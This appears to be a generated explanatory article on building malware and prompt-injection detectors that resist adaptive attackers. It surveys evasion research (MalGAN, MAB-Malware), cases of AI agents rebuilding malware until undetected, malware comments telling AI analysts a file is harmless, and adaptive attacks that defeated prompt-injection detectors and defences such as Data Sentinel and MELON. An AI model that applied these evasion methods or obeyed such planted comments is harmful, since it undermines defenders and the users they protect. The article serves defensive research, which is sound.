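# Designing security detectors that withstand adaptive and generative attackers

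## Detectors, evasion and attackers who adapt

A security detector is a program that labels an input malicious or benign. Antivirus software runs detectors on files, mail providers on messages that may be phishing, network operators on traffic, and chatbot companies on prompts. Unlike most other classifiers, detectors face people who want them to fail. When a detector blocks a malicious file, the file's author can alter it and resend it until a version gets through. Evasion means altering a malicious input so that the detector passes it but it still does its harm. An adaptive attacker is one who knows or learns how the defence works and fits the attack to it. Research on detectors that can withstand adaptive attackers goes back at least to the spam filters of the early 2000s, and it has become more urgent now that generative models can do the altering and retrying.

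Traditional antivirus programs search each new file for signatures, which are fixed patterns, such as byte sequences, that occur in known malware. This method is fast and works well on malware already in the database (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023, *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection*), but a malware author can rewrite the code until the pattern no longer appears. A learned detector instead derives its rule from many labelled examples, so it can flag a file that no analyst has examined. Most antivirus engines already relied on machine learning by 2021 (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021, *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*).

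### From a file to an alarm

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3.2 million files and several malware detectors trained on them, which show how learned detectors work. For each Windows program, the software computes 2,568 numbers, called features. Some record how often each byte value occurs and how random the bytes look. Others record the file's size, the presence of 76 informative strings or string patterns, the contents of the headers, the age of the signing certificate and any parsing errors. A few hundred small decision trees each test some of these features and add a little to the file's score or subtract a little from it. The detector flags the file if the final score reaches a threshold. Because the software never runs the program, the score depends on how the file is built and only indirectly on what it does. This leaves an attacker room to change how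 the file is built while preserving its behavior.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both. The EMBER2024 detector was trained on 52 weeks of files, and on files from the following 12 weeks it had a true positive rate of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%.

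One per cent sounds small, but it is far too high for most security work, because nearly everything a detector examines is benign. Suppose that one file in 1,000 is malicious and that a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 files, 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign ones. An analyst who works through all 1,089 alarms will find that about 8% are real. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are malicious,

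share of alarms that are real = (p × true positive rate) / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

Catching every one of the 100 malicious files would lift the result only to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate does much more:

| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
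| 0.01% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Axelsson (2000) gives the standard account of this effect in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He also drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He acknowledged that no one had run that experiment on intrusion detection. Still, Joyce and colleagues state that many malware tasks require a false positive rate below 0.1%.

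Malware classifiers often use conservatively high thresholds because benign files are so common, according to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The higher the threshold, the less an attacker has to reduce a file's score before it passes. If the defender responds by lowering the threshold, the classifier produces more false alarms.

### Evasion as a search

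Write s(x) for the score of a file x and t for the threshold, so that the detector flags x when s(x) ≥ t. The attacker starts with a malicious file whose score is too high, and with a set A(x) of permitted changes, meaning all the altered versions of x that the attacker could make and that would still serve the purpose. Evasion is then the search for

an x′ in A(x) such that s(x′) < t.

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) gives an influential version of this formula. Its attacker looks for the lowest score available within a maximum distance of the original file. Scoring just below the threshold would be enough in principle, but a defender could then catch the file by moving the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker aims lower.

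Distance is a convenient way to define A(x), and research on image classifiers relies on it heavily, allowing no pixel to change by more than some small amount. But Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that altered malware only has to keep its malicious behaviour while escaping detection, so it can be twice the size of the original.

The attacker's search depends on the set A(x), how the score responds to changes, the feedback from each attempt, and the resources each attempt takes. Each design principle that researchers have proposed affects at least one of these. Tying the score to properties that the attacker cannot alter without breaking the malware leaves less of A(x) worth searching. Combining detectors, adding randomness and retraining on past attacks all change the score. Watching for repeated queries reduces feedback and increases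 the resources each attempt takes. For some detectors, designers can even prove that a given set contains no evading version.

An evasive version of a given piece of malware may not exist. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) stresses that a defender who generates evasive malware to train on has no guarantee of obtaining even one successful sample. A failed attack alone therefore does not show whether there was no evasive version to find or the attacker searched badly.

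Evasion rates also depend heavily on the target. In 2023 Louthánová and colleagues tested several attack tools against antivirus products, and the best tool had an average evasion rate of 44%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the 2018 predecessor of the EMBER2024 detector, long the standard target in academic work, was much easier to evade than modern classifiers and commercial products. None of the tools in that study seemed able to evade the advanced classifiers within reasonable limits of time and file size. High evasion rates against the 2018 detector are therefore poor evidence of how an attack would perform against a current product.

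### Real files and lists of numbers

The attacker edits a file, but the score depends only on the numbers that the detector computes from it. Researchers call the set of real objects, such as programs, network traffic or messages, the problem space, and the set of number lists the feature space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formal treatment, in which a feature mapping φ turns each object x into a list of numbers φ(x). An attacker who knows the detector can often calculate which numbers to change and in which direction, but finding a working program that has those numbers is the hard part. The mapping has no inverse, because many programs can share one list and some lists belong to no program. Edits also have side effects. Adding material to a file to shift one feature also changes its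 size and byte frequencies, perhaps in a direction the attacker did not want.

Their paper also makes A(x) precise for real objects, with four conditions:

- The attacker must be able to carry out the changes automatically.
- The altered object must keep the behaviour that matters. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so in practice this means passing a set of tests.
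- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive ordinary processing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

In an experiment with 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues used an attack that met these conditions and still evaded both DREBIN, a leading detector of the time, and a version that other researchers had hardened against evasion. The attack took a few minutes per app.

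This distinction affects how to interpret almost any result in this field. An attack that edits only the numbers representing a program can succeed with changes that no working program could exhibit, which exaggerates the danger. Results can also understate the danger when a defence resists small changes to the numbers but has never been tested against the large, odd-looking changes that are easy to make to a real file.

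### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and can observe, and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the detector.

An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the detector's internals, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. The United States standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, places a range of grey-box cases between them, such as an attacker who knows which features the detector uses but not how it weighs them. Some black-box attackers see the detector's score and can tell whether an edit helped a little, while others see only the label and learn nothing until a file crosses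 the threshold. Even so, recent methods in NIST's survey typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker can also run the search on a surrogate detector, a copy or imitation of the target. Biggio and colleagues described making one by collecting files similar to those the target learned from and, where possible, training the imitation on the target's own labels. Security researchers have since used such an imitation to get past Proofpoint's commercial email filter, in a demonstration that NIST lists among its real-world cases.

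Designers have traditionally followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its whole design, and that only a key should need to stay secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it for military ciphers in 1883. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) discusses it alongside the version by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, "the enemy knows the system". There are practical reasons to apply the principle to detectors. An insider can leak a model, and anyone who owns a device that runs one can take the software apart, as *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) observes. For example, attackers can buy antivirus products, which run on customers' own computers.

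Designers can follow the principle without publishing their detector. Secrecy makes attacks harder, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes using it as one measure among many from relying on it as the main protection, which is what Kerckhoffs warned against. The principle does not forbid secrets altogether, but for Carlini and colleagues a legitimate secret must be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random quantity added to every output fails because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. A trained detector's weights also make a poor key, since replacing them means retraining and an attacker can imitate them from the detector's labels.

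### Test sets, drift and opponents

The usual way to measure a detector is to run it on a fixed set of previously unseen files. This gives its average performance on files that were written without that detector in mind. An adaptive attacker searches for inputs on which it fails, and may find one even if such inputs are very rare. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

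Data also change without any such search, as new programs and new kinds of malware appear. This is called concept drift, and it can be mild over short periods. On files up to 12 weeks newer than its training data, the EMBER2024 detector reached 0.997 on a summary measure that would be 1 if every malicious file scored higher than every benign one. The figure was 0.90 for malware families absent from the training data. It fell to 0.57 on 6,315 malicious files that roughly 70 antivirus products had all missed at first, though nobody had tailored those files to this detector. Part of that fall is an artefact, because the measure drops when malicious files are scarce in the test. But they were even scarcer in the test on new families, so most of the gap between 0.90 and 0.57 must come from the files themselves.

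A detector that keeps up with drift can still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a detector that regularly readjusts itself to new malware. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, was 100% for a white-box attacker who could edit the feature values directly and 13% for a black-box attacker who had to edit real programs. The two attackers differed both in what they knew and in what they could change, so the difference can't be attributed to secrecy alone. Training against either attack gave no protection from the other, which is a good reason to distrust claims of robustness that don't specify a threat model.

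Methods for drift fall short because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier, as *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out. The paper treats spam filtering as a game. The spammer incurs a penalty for each alteration and receives a reward if the message gets through, so the spammer picks the alterations that work with the smallest total penalty, provided the reward is larger. The filter's designer can work out these alterations in advance and build a filter to counter them. Finding an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, was intractable in general, so Dalvi and colleagues computed a single move for each player. In their experiments, the resulting filter did far better than an ordinary one.

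That calculation required each side to know the other's costs, and the spammer to know the filter exactly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about it to evade it. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, they found efficient ways to do this and demonstrated them on spam data.

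## How attackers use generative models against detectors

Lowd and Meek's attacker learned about a classifier by following a fixed procedure. A generative attacker uses a generative model or an AI agent to produce candidate attacks and revise them, and this revision makes the attacker adaptive.

Several other kinds of attack resemble those that use a trained generator. A gradient-based attack calculates how a small change in each feature value would affect the detector's score, then changes the values that lower it most. It requires access to the internals of the detector or a surrogate, and it usually starts from scratch with each new file, whereas a trained generator can apply what it learned from earlier files. A person can evade a detector by hand without knowing its internals, but every attempt takes skilled work. Much malware is written with AI help by someone who asks a language model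 for code and uses the result. Because no detector's verdict goes back to the model, the code is not tuned to evade a particular detector, though it may be new enough to get past a signature database.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial examples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) used this arrangement to build an attack called MalGAN. They assume the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can obtain its label for any input, but knows nothing about its algorithm or weights.

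Each program in their experiment is a list of 160 zeros and ones, which record whether the program calls each of 160 system functions. The generator takes a malware list m and ten random numbers z, and its output, once rounded, is a list o′ of features to add. The altered malware is then

m′ = m OR o′,

so every feature that was present stays present. Hu and Tan allowed only additions because removing a function that the malware needs could break it. The random numbers let the generator turn one piece of malware into many different versions.

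The generator has to find out which additions lower the score, but the target returns only a label. MalGAN therefore trains a surrogate detector D alongside the generator, and repeats four steps:

1. The generator alters a batch of malware.
2. The target detector labels this batch and a batch of benign programs.
3. The surrogate adjusts its weights to agree with the target's labels, even where the target is wrong.
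4. The generator adjusts its weights to reduce the average of log D(G(m, z)), where G(m, z) is its output before rounding.

The surrogate keeps learning from the generator's current output. To test how much this matters, Hu and Tan ran a gradient-based attack against a surrogate trained only on ordinary programs. The target, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), still caught 91% of the altered malware in the test set. Retraining the surrogate on the altered malware helped the attack on the files used for training, but the target still caught 90% of the test set. The same kind of detector caught 0.19% of the malware altered by MalGAN.

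Hu and Tan attacked six detectors, one of which took a vote among the other five. Before the attack, the detectors' true positive rates on the test set were between 92% and 96%. After it, no rate exceeded 0.19% when the attacker and defender had trained on the same programs, or 2.11% when they had trained on different ones.

Hu and Tan also tested retraining as a defense. After they retrained the random forest on MalGAN's output, it detected all of the altered malware. But when they retrained MalGAN against the new detector, the true positive rate fell back to zero within a single pass through the data. Ten rounds of this gave the same result. They concluded that retraining could hardly work, because defenders need time to collect and label new malware, while the attacker can respond as soon as an update comes out.

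The main objection to all of these results is that MalGAN produces only lists of features. Hu and Tan did not build programs with those features or show that the malware still worked. Adding an unused function call is easier than most edits, so turning the list into a working program may be easier here than elsewhere. But a detector like EMBER2024 computes many other features, and building the program would change some of those too.

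The training loop also needs many labels. By Hu and Tan's figures, each pass through the data covers about 32,000 pieces of altered malware, and the attack on the random forest took about 40 passes, which comes to more than a million labels. In a real attack, someone would have to build and scan a program to get each label. Hu and Tan assume that malware authors can get a copy of the detector, which would make the scanning easy, but they would still have to build the programs. The finding about retraining depends on the same assumption, and it concerns one type of detector with 160 features. Hu and Tan also report no false positive rates, so it is unclear how many benign programs the retrained detector flagged.

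*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) applied a similar design to network traffic, with more careful limits on what the generator could change. The dataset it used, NSL-KDD, describes each connection with 41 features in four groups: basic properties of the connection, its content, statistics on related connections in the past two seconds, and similar statistics over the past 100 connections. For each type of attack, the generator had to leave unchanged the groups that represent the attack's function. A denial-of-service attack, for example, overwhelms a target to make it unavailable, so the generator could not alter the basic properties or the two-second statistics, only the content features and the 100-connection statistics. Detection rates still approached zero for several kinds of detector.

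This restriction is better than none, but it treats the groups as independent. A flood of connections that raises the two-second counts will also appear among the last 100 connections, so a record that shows the flood in only one of these places may describe traffic that nobody could send. Lin and colleagues altered records in a dataset, so their experiment could not reveal this problem.

### Learning which edits work

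Attackers can use reinforcement learning to attack with real files. In this method, a program receives a reward when an action succeeds and learns to favour the actions that were rewarded. Here the actions are edits to a malware file that should leave the malware's behaviour unchanged. The program produces candidate files and revises them in response to the detector, although it is not a generative model in the narrow sense.

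*MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice of edit as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to good ones. Each "machine" in MAB-Malware is an edit together with the material it inserts. The system counts each machine's successes (α) and failures (β), with both counts starting at 1. To choose the next edit, it draws a random number from each machine's Beta(α, β) distribution and takes the machine with the highest draw. The average draw is α / (α + β), so edits with a good record are usually chosen, but an edit with few trials has a wide distribution and is still chosen sometimes.

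When a file evades the detector, the system removes each edit in turn to see whether the file still evades it, and credits only the edits that were necessary. Usually one or two were enough. The system also adds the material from a successful edit to the options it can try on other files, so each success can make the next one easier.

Song and colleagues ran the attack on 5,000 malware files, using only the labels the detectors returned. It evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, on 98% of the files MalConv had originally detected, and the EMBER classifier of the time on 74%. Against the static classifiers of three commercial antivirus products, which examine files without running them, it succeeded on between 32% and 48% of a smaller set. Much of this success came from the edits themselves rather than from learning which ones to choose. On two of the products, learning raised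 the evasion rate by only 8% to 9% over choosing edits at random, and on the third it made almost no difference in the end.

Over 80% of files that evaded one machine-learning classifier also evaded another, but fewer than 7% carried over between these classifiers and the commercial products. Practising on an open academic model therefore prepares an attacker poorly for a commercial product, at least with this kind of file edit.

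The same work shows why altered files have to be run to check that they still work. Song and colleagues tested the edits in Gym-Malware, an earlier reinforcement-learning tool, and found that over 60% of files either would not run or behaved differently after a single edit. When they rewrote most of the edits with more safeguards, the share fell below 4%. Evasion rates from the older tool therefore count many files that were no longer working malware.

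These results are from 2020, when the standard academic target was much easier to evade than current detectors are. The biggest change for attackers since then is that language models can now rewrite a program's source code, whereas earlier tools mostly made superficial edits to a finished file.

### Agents that read the verdict and revise

*LLMalMorph* (2025) tested such rewriting without any feedback from a detector. An openly available language model produced 618 variants of ten Windows malware samples by rewriting them one function at a time, under six general instructions such as optimising or reorganising the code. About 73% of the variants triggered fewer antivirus engines than the original, though the typical reduction for the more complex malware was only 10% to 15%. Against one machine-learning detector, the attack success rate reached 91% for some samples. A person had to fix code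 that would not compile. In the four samples that the researchers checked, at least 66% of the evasive variants kept their function. Some malware now requests its own rewrites. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's researchers had described PROMPTFLUX, which asks the Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour but, because it works on a timer, gives the model no information about which versions would evade a detector.

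An agent can scan each version of the malware and pass the result back to the model. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, by the security company Sophos, describes the company's investigation of an attacker who had set up virtual machines running Sophos and CrowdStrike security products, plus one without such a product for comparison. AI agents helped to write malware, test it against the products and revise it, and the attacker developed nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 evasion techniques. The agents' first reports showed a high failure rate. Later reports gave a success rate of almost 100%, but the recorded test output did not necessarily support this, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy.

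People still directed the work and reviewed the results in that case, but Sophos estimated in a later summary, *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026), that about 12 agents had done in a few days what would have taken a human weeks. Sophos found the operation because its product, running on one of the attacker's test machines, sent back alerts.

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 automated more of the loop. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes it as a Russian espionage operation, consistent with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents monitored whether security products flagged the group's malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and they were designed to continue until it went undetected.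 The group then placed the new version on servers for use in live operations. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

Anthropic argues that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders." Espionage groups used to build custom tools and use them until defenders recognised them, then had to spend time and money on replacements. If agents can make the replacements quickly, the attacker loses little when a tool is detected, while the defender still has to find the new malware, analyse it and distribute an update.

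Anthropic writes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", bypass traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them. The account of GTG-20006 does not give the number of rebuilds, how long each took, what share succeeded or how long a rebuilt version stayed undetected. It shows that a capable group ran the loop in real operations, but not that the group consistently outpaced defenders. The argument is also specifically about static detections, which examine a file rather than its behaviour.

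### How common such attacks are

Figures from the security company Palo Alto Networks seem to suggest the opposite. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), its research team, Unit 42, collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI. Only 12 turned up on customers' computers outside test environments, and the company's products detected all 12. Most of the rest were demonstrations, samples that organisations used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with AI branding. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs, and that existing methods, including behavioural analysis, catch it.

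The sample is a poor guide to whether generative attackers pose a large or small threat. The inclusion criteria were broad enough to admit cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename, which lowers the proportion of serious threats. The samples came from public collections, published research and the company's own analysis reports, so they could not include malware that nobody had detected. The perfect detection rate is therefore little evidence of how often malware evades detection. The records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, before Anthropic's cases, which run from December 2025 to August 2026.

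Later casework from Sophos covers part of that gap. Between July 2025 and June 2026, its analysts tagged 86 incident-response cases for AI involvement, and a review confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. Arctic Wolf, another security company, examined AI-assisted malware and found that signature-based antivirus products had missed 39% of the samples at the time of collection. It could link only 1.4% to known targeted attacks. These figures are consistent with a few capable groups running loops like that of GTG-20006, but they don't establish how many such groups exist.

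### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Some defenders now use language models to examine suspicious files. The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, so it may follow a sentence in the file that resembles an instruction. An attacker can put such a sentence in a comment without risk of breaking the malware, because comments have no effect when the program runs.

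Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, has tracked the practice. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a simple script with a comment assuring AI readers that the script was harmless. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. In Talos's tests, the most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

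That is a high failure rate for the attacker, but adding the comment takes almost no effort. The comment can also expose the attack, because it must be readable to influence the model. A detector can therefore search for it, and legitimate programs have little reason to include instructions for an AI analyst on what to conclude. Fetterman advises building the analysis system to treat text in a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

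Attackers write other messages to make the model refuse to analyse the file. WeLiveSecurity, the research site of the antivirus company ESET, advises running further checks when the model produces no output. Otherwise, a refusal could have the same effect as a benign label.

### What changes for a designer

Generative models make each attempt to evade a detector cheaper. Suppose an attempt costs the attacker c and has a probability p of passing the detector. If attempts are independent, a success takes 1/p attempts and costs c/p on average. If automation cuts c by a factor of 100, p must fall by the same factor to keep that average cost unchanged. A detector that catches 99% of attempts would then have to catch 99.99%, without flagging more benign files.

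Cheap attempts also mean more of them. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of evading the detector, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 500 has a chance of over 99%. A true positive rate measured on one version of each file is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector resists an attacker who can keep trying. The designer can still affect how risky it is to keep trying. An attacker with an offline copy of the detector can test in private, but one who has to use the defender's service, or a product that reports back, risks exposure with each attempt, as the attacker in the Sophos case discovered. Monitoring for repeated queries can reveal this testing.

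Real attempts aren't independent. A hundred nearly identical files will tend to pass or fail together, so they may be little more useful to an attacker than one. Varied rewrites bring the attempts closer to the independence assumed in the calculation above. They also reduce what a defender can learn from each captured file, because a signature or retrained detector that detects one version may miss the next. Defenders can use language models to generate variety too, and *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) proposes training detectors on such rewrites.

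The benefit of rebuilding malware faster depends on how quickly the defender updates. If a new version works for u days until an update catches it, and the attacker then needs r days to build a replacement, then over many cycles the attacker has working malware for a share u / (u + r) of the time. If updates take a week and rebuilding takes three weeks, the share is 25%. Cutting the rebuilding time to three days, roughly the change that Sophos described, raises the share to 70%. The defender would have to deliver updates within one day to bring it back to 25%. Attackers can also increase u by blocking security updates on the victim's machine, as some of GTG-20006's malware was designed to do.

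The calculation assumes that a rebuild is enough to escape the detector. That is often true when the detector examines how a file is built, which agents can change easily, but less likely when it monitors what the program does. As Sophos's chief technology officer noted, attackers who use AI still have to get in, move through the network and send data out through channels that defenders can observe. A detector that relies on these actions forces the attacker to change the operation as well as the code.

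## What counts as evidence that a detector is robust

Robustness is relative to a threat model. Let A(x) be the set of permitted versions of a malicious input x. A detector holds on x if no attacker within the threat model's limits could find a version in A(x) that scores below the detection threshold. Let R be the share of malicious inputs on which the detector holds.

R can't exceed the true positive rate, because the attacker can always submit the original input unaltered. R can be far lower than that rate, as it was for the detectors that MalGAN attacked. R also means little without a false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has an R of 100%.

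Running a detector against a collection of known attacks says little more about R. Such a collection covers only a few of the versions in A(x), and usually their authors wrote them before the detector existed. A better test uses an attack tailored to the detector, but its result is still ambiguous. If the attack succeeds on a share S of malicious inputs, then

1 − S = R + M,

where M is the share of inputs on which some permitted attack would have worked but this one did not. The test measures only the sum. If an attack fails on 80% of files, R could be 80% or zero. Stronger attacks reduce M, but only a proof can show that it is zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a negative goal. The designer has to try as hard as possible to break the detector, and the evidence is only as good as the attempt.

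### Attacks that fail for the wrong reasons

Much of what researchers know about such attempts comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting these images. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Against attacks tailored to each method, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

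One of the ten detectors used a second neural network to separate altered images from ordinary ones. It caught 98% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector together, and every attempt succeeded with changes only about 10% larger than before. Another detector measured how much the classifier's answers varied when parts of it were switched off at random. It still caught 60% of the images from their first tailored attack, and would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. They then changed the attack to minimise a quantity averaged over the randomness, and 98% of attempts succeeded.

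A defence can make an attack fail without removing any evasive inputs. Suppose a designer rounds every score to the nearest hundredth. A tiny change to a feature now usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. But nearly every file that evaded the detector before still does, and an attacker can find these files by making larger changes and comparing the scores.

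*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect and described three causes. A defence may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may use randomness, so that the gradient differs each time the attacker calculates it. Or it may chain so many calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The paper examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

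One of the seven defences converted each pixel into a row of zeros and ones. When its designers attacked it, the classifier kept 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero by using the real conversion to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The two defences that did not rely on the effect both trained the classifier on attacks. Their claims were modest but held up, and the better one kept 47% accuracy under attack.

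Several symptoms can reveal that an attack's search is blocked. Random guessing may find evasive inputs that the gradient-based attack misses, or a black-box attacker may do better than a white-box attacker, who can do everything the black-box attacker can and more. An attack may also sometimes fail even with no limit on the changes it can make, when it should always succeed because the attacker could replace the malicious input with a benign one.

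Many malware detectors block gradients without being designed to. The score of a detector built from decision trees, such as the EMBER2024 one, stays constant until some feature crosses a cut-off. A gradient-based attack on it would fail, so the failure would not be evidence that it is robust. MAB-Malware, which needs no gradients, evaded an earlier tree-based EMBER detector on most files.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test by their designers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose 13 of these defences and circumvented every one without new techniques (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

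One of the 13 was a detector that added noise to an image and flagged it if the classifier's scores shifted in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images that are either very close to the boundary between two classes or classified with unusually high confidence, and that the detector was detecting these traits. They instead designed attack images to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class. Detection fell to 17%, and to zero once they also accounted for the noise. The detector was recognising particular attack methods, and any detector tested on the output of only a few tools may have the same flaw.

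Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Language models have since made these attacks easier to automate.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of testing to 12 defences for systems built on language models. Each defence was meant to stop either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content the model should refuse to produce. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, as in the malware comments that Talos collected. Three of the defences added wording to the prompt, three trained the model on attacks, four were stand-alone detectors, and two relied on information hidden from the attacker.

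The attacks came from four families: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human attackers. Each repeats the same cycle of proposing candidates, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the method. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. More than 500 people took part in the human attacks, competing for $20,000 in prizes. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, although the designers of most had originally reported rates near zero.

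The stand-alone detectors examined text before it reached an AI agent that was carrying out simulated office tasks. To succeed, an attack had to pass the detector and also make the agent perform the attacker's task. In the search, one language model wrote new versions after seeing the results of earlier ones, including the detector's score and its verdict, for up to 800 queries. These were the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

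| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries when the search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so adaptation alone does not explain their failure. PIGuard shows the gap between the fixed and adaptive tests most clearly. It was also the most resistant of the four detectors, but with it in place the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as before. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such resistance would survive if the designers adjusted the detectors to an acceptable false positive rate. Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine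 office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many real notes.

These rates describe the detector and the model together. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent's model, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a detector and 49% of the time with PIGuard. Anyone who saw only the 49% figure might credit the detector with resistance that came from the model.

Nasr and colleagues also state that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks. But they report detailed results only for individual defences, so there is less evidence for this claim than for the others.

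The remaining two defences relied on the attacker lacking some piece of information. Data Sentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats the input as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. Reinforcement learning produced text that redefined the model's task but still let it repeat the key, which bypassed the defence every time. However, the attacker's reward depended partly on how likely the separate model was to produce the key, which an outsider could calculate only with a copy of the system and its key.

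MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action probably came from something it read. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked. When the full design was provided, the search found text that took effect only in the real run, and it succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret therefore gave some protection, but not much. Replacing the summary request after a leak would probably not restore that protection, because an attacker who knows there are two runs can look for other differences between them.

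### From a failed test to a failed deployment

These results show that the detectors are not robust under the study's threat model. To conclude that they would fail in use, one also has to assume that real attackers have similar resources, receive similar feedback and face a similar system.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a large amount of computing power because, they say, they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Cryptography also relies on limits to computation, but breaking it would take more computing power than any existing technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day does not offer comparable protection. Athalye and colleagues had similarly argued in 2018 that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

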